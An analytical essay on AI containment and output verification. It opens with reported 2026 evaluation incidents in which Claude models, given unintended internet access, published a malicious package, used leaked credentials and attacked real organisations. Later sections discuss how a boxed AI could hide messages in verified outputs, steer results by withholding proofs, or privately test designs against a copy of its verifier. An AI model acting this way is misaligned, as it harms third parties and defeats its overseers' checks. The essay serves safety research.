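In 2026, the AI company Anthropic found both unlisted channels and unlisted receivers in its own safety tests. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, believed this, but the machines had a working connection. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies.

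In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry while trying to attack a fictional company. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's systems. The model did not know this company existed when it published the package.

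The testers' causal model and the actual path looked roughly like this:

Expected: Claude → simulated network

Actual: Claude → internet → package registry → 15 outside systems → one company's database

Both the internet connection and the scanners receiving output through it were unlisted. A tester who had known about the connection might still not have thought of the scanners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a September follow-up, concludes that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors looking for dangerous packages. The model hadn't chosen any of these systems, but once one had sent back credentials, the model could direct its next steps at a specific company.

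Two other exercises led to attacks on real organisations. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In the other, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that that target was real.

Checking a small sample of test runs would probably have missed all of this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found attacks on real organisations in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks.

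Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. It found them in August, and they showed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its account of what the models believed. In July, it wrote that they had attacked real systems because they thought these were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' written output alone. When researchers showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's output had clearly stated this in only about 1% of its steps.

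A plain statement of the facts did help. When the researchers replayed part of the run with an added line saying that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Because the transcripts were edited, these results may not show exactly what the model would have done in the original test.

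These incidents are weak evidence of how well isolation works, because the intended isolation was absent. The testers' description of the channel was wrong. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the machines had been offline as planned. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is better evidence, because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

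### What still holds when a receiver is missing

Some limits can be established without knowing what happens after an output leaves the system. If the AI's only channel carries ten bits, the AI can choose among at most 1,024 probability distributions over the future, whether or not anyone knows about the warehouse. Discovering the purchasing program changes one of those distributions but doesn't add another.

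The selection bound limits the probability of harm to 2^k × p. The factor 2^k doesn't depend on how the world works, but p, the risk from a random output, does. In the warehouse example, 2^k is 1,024 and the true value of p is 0.9/1,024, so the bound is 0.9, exactly the chance of a fire if the AI names 613. But the designer's graph has no path to a fire, so the designer would wrongly take p to be zero and conclude that the AI can't cause one.

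| Claim about the AI | If a receiver is missing from the model | If a channel is missing from the model |
|---|---|---|
| It can choose among at most 2^k distributions | Still true | May be false |
| The probability of harm is at most 2^k × p | True only if p includes that receiver | May be false |
| It can spend at most $500 a day from an account | Still true | True if the bank enforces the cap on the whole account |
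| None of its outputs affects Y | May be false | Other routes may still affect Y |

Designers could estimate p without a causal model by posting random numbers in the real world and counting disasters. If n independent trials produce none, they can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. With this method, they would need about 307,000 disaster-free trials to show that a ten-bit AI has at most a 1% chance of causing harm, but only 600 for a one-bit AI. This is an advantage of narrow channels, but the receivers have to be present during the trials, and the result may no longer hold if a new warehouse opens the following week.

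### A low-impact AI with one exemption

An AI may know about paths that its designers have missed, so one way to deal with them is to give the AI a reason to avoid using them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an AI that maximises:

U = u − μ × R

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, R measures how much it affects the world, and μ sets how heavily that effect is penalized.

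R compares the world in which the AI is switched on (X) with the world in which it never is. To make the second case possible, the signal that starts the AI passes through a noisy wire, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of R describes each world by a long list of values, V, perhaps billions of them. The values could include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change in the probability of any combination of these values, v:

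R = max over v of | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X) |

The designers only need enough varied measurements that the AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They don't have to list every path from the AI to the world. The AI estimates R from its own knowledge, which might include paths that nobody else knows about.

However, a useful message is supposed to affect the world. Even the news that an AI had given advice might influence economic policy or the development of other AIs. With a strong enough penalty, the AI might do nothing, and if the designers gradually reduced the penalty, it might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

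Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider exempting the message. A backup device sends a random message if the AI stays off, and the penalty compares worlds in which the message, O, is the same:

R = max over v of | P(V = v | X, O) − P(V = v | not X, O) |

If the foundation's AI names 613, the design compares the result with a world in which the backup device happened to name 613. The warehouse is just as likely to burn down in both, so the AI is not penalized for the fire. But if the AI also sent emails through a forgotten network connection, their effects would appear only in the world where it was on, and it would be penalized for them. The design therefore discourages the AI from using unlisted channels but does nothing about unlisted receivers of the message. Armstrong and Levinstein say that it confines the risk to the output, which can still be very dangerous.

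A variant exempts success from the penalty instead of the message. For example, if the foundation announced after a year that the chosen project had succeeded, the penalty would compare the AI's world with worlds in which a random choice had led to the same announcement. Warehouse fires would normally be rare in those worlds, so choosing 613 would carry a penalty, provided the measurements could detect the fire and the AI knew about it. This protection would disappear if 613 were the only project that could succeed.

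Both versions depend on the AI having and keeping this goal. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI able to modify itself might change how it calculates R, and that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They propose a fix for the second problem but point out that people stop patching a design when they can't think of any more objections, which may be before it is safe.

### Why an undecidability proof says little about a short list

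In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. They based their proof on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single method can answer this correctly for every program.

The proof starts with any program T that is harmless by itself. A second program runs T and then, if T stops, carries out an operation known to harm people. The second program is therefore harmful exactly when T stops. If a checker could correctly identify whether every program is harmful, it could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that one of its available operations harms people.

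The theorem rules out a checker that works for all of the infinitely many possible programs, but the foundation needs answers about only 1,024 outputs. If someone defines "harmful" precisely, for example as raising the probability of a fire by at least 1% in the world as it is today, a table could list each output as harmful or harmless. There are 2^1,024 ways to fill in the table, and one of them is correct. A program that looks up each output in the correct table will always stop and give the right answer, so the problem is decidable.

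The difficulty is that nobody knows which table is correct, and finding out requires facts about warehouses and laboratories, not a solution to the halting problem. The foundation doesn't need to predict how the AI will reach its answer, because it can examine every number the AI might name.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No method can identify them for every size, but people can still identify them for particular sizes. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state candidates remained unresolved. An online collaboration completed the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

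*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes the same objection about programs. Engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and they can design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary code. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that a complex program may have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting them.

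The theorem is more relevant if a receiver runs the AI's outputs as programs and allows them to be any length. But limiting the programs' length and running time makes the number of cases finite. Testers can run a program for an hour to see what it does in its first hour, but they will only see its effects on the systems they have connected to it.

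## Checking outputs before they take effect

A mathematical proof can cover everything a program could ever do, while running the program for an hour shows only what it does in that hour. A computer can check such a proof, so designers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if it was an AI. They could therefore let an AI write long outputs and have a verifier check each one before it takes effect.

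### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 4,087 takes some trial and error. But anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 61 × 67 works, without knowing how or why someone found those numbers.

Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the question is whether a large sudoku puzzle has a solution, for example, the certificate is the completed grid. A "no" may have no short certificate, because proving it might require ruling out every way of filling in the grid. Nobody knows whether computers could also find every certificate quickly, a question called the P versus NP problem.

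Formal proofs have the same advantage. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, each step must follow from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time, which requires no insight.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), and the Lean version has about 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes, roughly 1/2,000 of the time the work took.

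### An oracle that can only prove theorems

In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe an extreme version of this idea. People write down a theorem, and an AI inside a shielded box sends a proof of it to a simple checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof. The AI isn't given the checker's exact code, which makes it harder for the AI to find and exploit a bug in the checker. In another version, thermite destroys the checker afterwards.

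This is safer than an ordinary one-bit oracle. If the operators ask an ordinary oracle which of two policies is better, it can give either answer, and the operators may be unable to tell whether it is steering them. When the question is whether a theorem can be proved, the AI can't make a sound checker output 1 unless a proof exists.

However, the AI can always get a 0 by sending nonsense. If the operators submit ten theorems that it could prove, it can produce any of 1,024 patterns of ones and zeros by choosing which proofs to withhold. That gives it as much choice as the foundation's AI has when it names a proposal. It could use that pattern to discourage one line of research and encourage another. It might also send a signal through its response time.

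The operators can deal with timing by releasing every result at a fixed hour. They could deal with withheld proofs by deciding in advance what to ask after each possible result, or by giving the same theorem to several different AIs. Both of these precautions are incomplete, because a plan made in advance may be a poor one, and it's hard to catch an AI withholding a proof when nobody knows how difficult the theorem is.

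### Safe but useless

Even a safe oracle is useful only if its operators have a question worth asking. The Riemann hypothesis used to be a standard example of a question that an oracle could answer without helping much. Learning that it is true would please mathematicians, but it wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky and alexei accept that people might be able to foresee everything this oracle could do. They object that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems have proofs. They also doubt that humanity could indefinitely keep an agreement to build no other kind of AI.

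Researchers in a young field such as AI safety often don't know which theorem they need. Most of their work is finding the right definitions and statements, and an oracle that outputs one bit can't suggest any. This limits how much the oracle could help with AI safety, even if it sped up mathematics as a whole. If the operators let it propose theorems, its outputs would again carry enough information that it could influence how people design the next AI.

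Yudkowsky and Soares give a general version of this dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* An AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. People build AI to change the world, for example by curing cancer, and asking it to invent a new technology gives it enormous influence. In their example, the safety disappears when Alice builds an invention she can't fully understand.

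The first half of the dilemma is hard to dispute, since an AI that affects nothing also helps nobody. The second half is weaker. Opening a channel removes the guarantee of no effect, but the added danger depends on what passes through the channel and who receives it. The bar for usefulness in this debate is also high. A machine that could prove whether a pacemaker's software ever skips a beat would be very useful to a hospital, but it would count as "useless" here because it couldn't prevent a catastrophe caused by another AI.

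### Questions with only one acceptable answer

A more ambitious proposal would use an untrusted AI to solve any problem whose answer a trusted program can check. For problems in NP, the AI supplies a certificate that the program checks. For harder problems, the program sends the AI a series of queries and checks its replies, in an interactive proof.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So if the friend is right 20 times in a row, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference.

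By asking random questions in a similar way, a fairly modest computer can check the answer to any problem that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, however long solving it takes. These problems include working out perfect play in many board games and proving that something does not exist, which certificates often can't do.

Operators can use a proof checker to get a whole design from a boxed AI without letting the AI choose any of it. They write a specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Only one design fits that description, so each bit has only one correct value. The operators ask for one bit at a time, starting with "Does the design begin with a 0?", and the AI must prove each answer to the checker. A design of a million bits takes about a million questions.

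This differs from a limit on message length because a million bits leave the box, but the AI chooses only whether to cooperate. If it could stop at any point, it would have about a million places to stop, or about 20 bits of choice. The operators can reduce this to one bit by discarding any incomplete design.

Answering the checker's questions might take the AI far more computing than solving the original problem. The operators also have to state mathematically what they want, which is feasible for a computer chip but very hard for a cancer drug. A correct answer can still do harm. The proposal lists finding software flaws and breaking codes among its likely uses, and both would be valuable to criminals.

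Even a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous design by accident. The alphabetical rule prevents the AI from picking a design because it is dangerous, but it doesn't make the first design on the list a good one.

Engineers already use the simplest form of this idea for commercial software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where two AI provers try to prove that it is correct. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the engineers don't have to trust the provers.

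### What returns when people read the output

Most users would want to read the proof or design that passed the check, and few would require it to be the alphabetically first one that passes. Without that requirement, the AI can choose among all the outputs that would pass. If there are N of them, its choice can convey up to log2(N) bits to the user.

N is usually enormous. If a program contains 100 pairs of neighbouring lines whose order makes no difference, there are 2^100 versions of the program that all do the same thing, and the AI can hide a 100-bit message in its choice of version. If one line in every 100 of the Riemann proof could be written in either of two ways, the proof would have room for 170,000 hidden bits, or about 21,000 characters.

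A program that rewrites every output in a standard style would remove many of these choices, but not the important ones, such as which of two working designs the AI submits. Both designs might pump ten litres a minute, but one might leak after five years. If the specification has no requirement about leaks, the verifier accepts both.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) raises a similar concern about mathematical software. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, usually return an answer without a proof. An AI could exploit flaws in these systems to give answers that are hard to verify and serve a hidden plan. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting the systems to theorem provers so that users can check each answer.

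A very good but imperfect verifier may also protect people much less against an AI than against ordinary mistakes. If it rejects 999 of every 1,000 harmful designs, it will almost certainly catch an engineer's harmful mistake. But an AI that can run a copy of the verifier could privately test harmful designs until one passes, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and submit only that one.

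### What a check certifies

A successful check shows that an output meets a specification, if certain assumptions hold. But even a one-line specification may not express what people wanted.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

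People would notice a mistake that made a statement false, because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem took up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. He considered the proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

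Verified software has to deal with the physical world as well. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct with a computer's help. Each system lets several computers behave like one reliable machine, for example by keeping copies of the same data. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

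| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to disks, networks and users | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was already certain to be true |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | – |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no errors in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the computers in agreement. That is impressive because they looked specifically for such errors, and ordinary systems of this kind have many. The proofs worked where they applied. The bugs were at the edges of what the proofs covered, often in just a few hundred lines of code.

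One of these bugs let a user insert extra commands into a request, because the server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check users' text for them. Another crashed the server when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a logically correct function used too much memory. The proof did not cover memory use.

The other specification bug shows that a proof can leave out an important feature. One system recognised duplicate requests, so a customer who clicked "pay" twice would pay only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verification tool still accepted the program. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included the feature. Users would probably have assumed that it was included.

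These were three research prototypes, so the numbers may not apply to other software. But AI-written programs have the same kind of gap. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved it correct. The theorem, which de Moura (2026) displays in full in *Lean*, guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original, but not that the compressed file is any smaller.

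### Bugs in the checker

The checker is also a program, and it may have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how security researchers got the proof checker Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. They asked for a tiny piece of a text at a position far past its end. Lean's logical rules gave an empty piece, while its compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction like this can be used to prove anything.

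The trick worked only if a proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean lists that reliance as an extra assumption. The developers fixed the problem within five days.

Bugs also turned up in the kernel itself in 2026, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He still built a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof relies on standard set theory, which nearly all mathematicians trust.

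Checking an AI's output can itself give the AI an unplanned way to act. Lean files are programs, and parts of them run while the proof compiles. Buzzard tested Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof, the checkers used an exported list of logical steps that could not run any code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

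That statement shows what a careful check involves. The theorem came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. It would be very hard for one bug to make all of them accept a faulty proof.

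### A guarantee about the world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from software to everything an AI does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, rather than a proof that none can occur.

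A water tank shows how this could work. The tank holds 100 litres, and a pump fills it at no more than 10 litres a minute. The gauge may be wrong by up to 5 litres, and the valve takes up to 30 seconds to close, during which up to 5 more litres may flow in. If the controller always starts to close the valve when the gauge shows 90 litres, the tank can't overflow. The designer doesn't need to know the exact flow or the gauge's exact error, only their limits.

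Designers who are unsure which world model is right can also use several and weight the risk under each by how likely they think that model is.

The most obvious objection is that any model may leave out some causal paths. If a neighbour puts a hose in the tank, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible. It also says the model doesn't have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the task.

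This is a good answer for a tank, where a fence might be enough to keep the neighbour out, but it is much less convincing for a published message. The foundation's announcement of proposal 613, for example, caused a purchasing program to order dangerous chemicals. The verifier has to reject all 1,024 proposals if unknown readers in the world model might react to any number in any way, but it approves proposal 613 if they are modelled as doing nothing. To do better, the designers need to know how real readers behave, which they can't learn from a theorem prover.

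The Scientist AI's guardrail uses a learned estimate of the risk instead of requiring a proof, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents study existing software, decide what it should do, write specifications and prove theorems about it, with almost no human labour. In three projects, the workflow produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

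Formally verifying an AI's outputs is useful for finding mistakes, but it would be a poor way to restrain an untrusted AI. If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose what the verifier checks. A proof about an autopilot's code also doesn't establish how a damaged propeller behaves in a storm.

### The useless question gets an answer

As of 2026, AI systems have settled several famous mathematical problems, which tests the idea that proofs are safe but useless. They have even proved the Riemann hypothesis, which once seemed to show how little a provability oracle could do.

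A mathematician who was already 95% sure that a proof existed would learn less than a tenth of a bit of information from a bare "yes". Alpöge released far more than that by publishing the whole proof, which would fill more than 250,000 pages according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

People are finding the proof much harder to understand than to check. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages and still depended on 13 statements it did not prove.

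Written explanations can also differ from what the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The theorem is still correct, because Lean checked a valid proof of it, but no machine has verified the written argument.

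Sometimes the formal version doesn't cover the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these theorems, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

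Most people will rely on the checkers anyway. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

### What the proofs did to mathematicians

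The effects on the profession were large even though nearly all of the outputs were harmless and true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. In the past, a famous solution usually brought new methods, which mathematicians then explained, simplified and taught to students. The medallists fear that companies producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

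The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already took up thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. He argues that it may take many mathematicians to understand an AI's proof, as it often did with human proofs.

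*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) is an anonymous survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and that more than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was draining their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents still paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they were afraid of falling behind.

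The survey probably overstates the gloom, since worried people have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI. It started small, within one department, and spread from there, so the respondents are not a random sample. They also answered before the Riemann proof appeared, which may have changed some minds in either direction. And people who say they might leave a profession may not leave it.

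AI has also changed how mathematicians publish and share credit. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, held back a result because the proof checker Lean had not yet verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The claim started a dispute over credit, Harrison Dupré reports.

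A proof checker can't settle such a dispute, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not where the idea came from. Authorship has also become unclear. OpenAI listed itself as the sole author on its 722 papers, and Friedman thinks it deliberately kept the mathematicians it employs anonymous. The Fields medallists complain that companies announce results too quickly to cite earlier work properly.

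### Who did the steering

None of these systems was a provability oracle. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof himself, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The two could exchange any ideas, and only the finished proof had to pass a strict check.

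People at the companies also decided what to release and when. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published its papers while some of the Lean proofs were still incomplete. If OpenAI had released one paper a week with careful explanations, publishing the same theorems would have taken nearly 14 years, and mathematicians might have reacted quite differently.

The episode is therefore good evidence that correct, checked outputs can affect many people, some of them seriously, but not that the AI systems steered those effects. Trying to prove a theorem does not require a view on whether graduate students should change careers, and the companies' choices are enough to explain how the results reached the public.

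Strict confinement would have prevented only some of this. Suppose a provability oracle had been given the Riemann hypothesis, output only a 1 to show that it had found a proof, and destroyed the proof. Mathematicians would have had no 17 million lines to study and no method to argue about. But they would all still have learned that a machine could prove the hypothesis, and that might be all a student needed to know when deciding whether to spend ten years on number theory.
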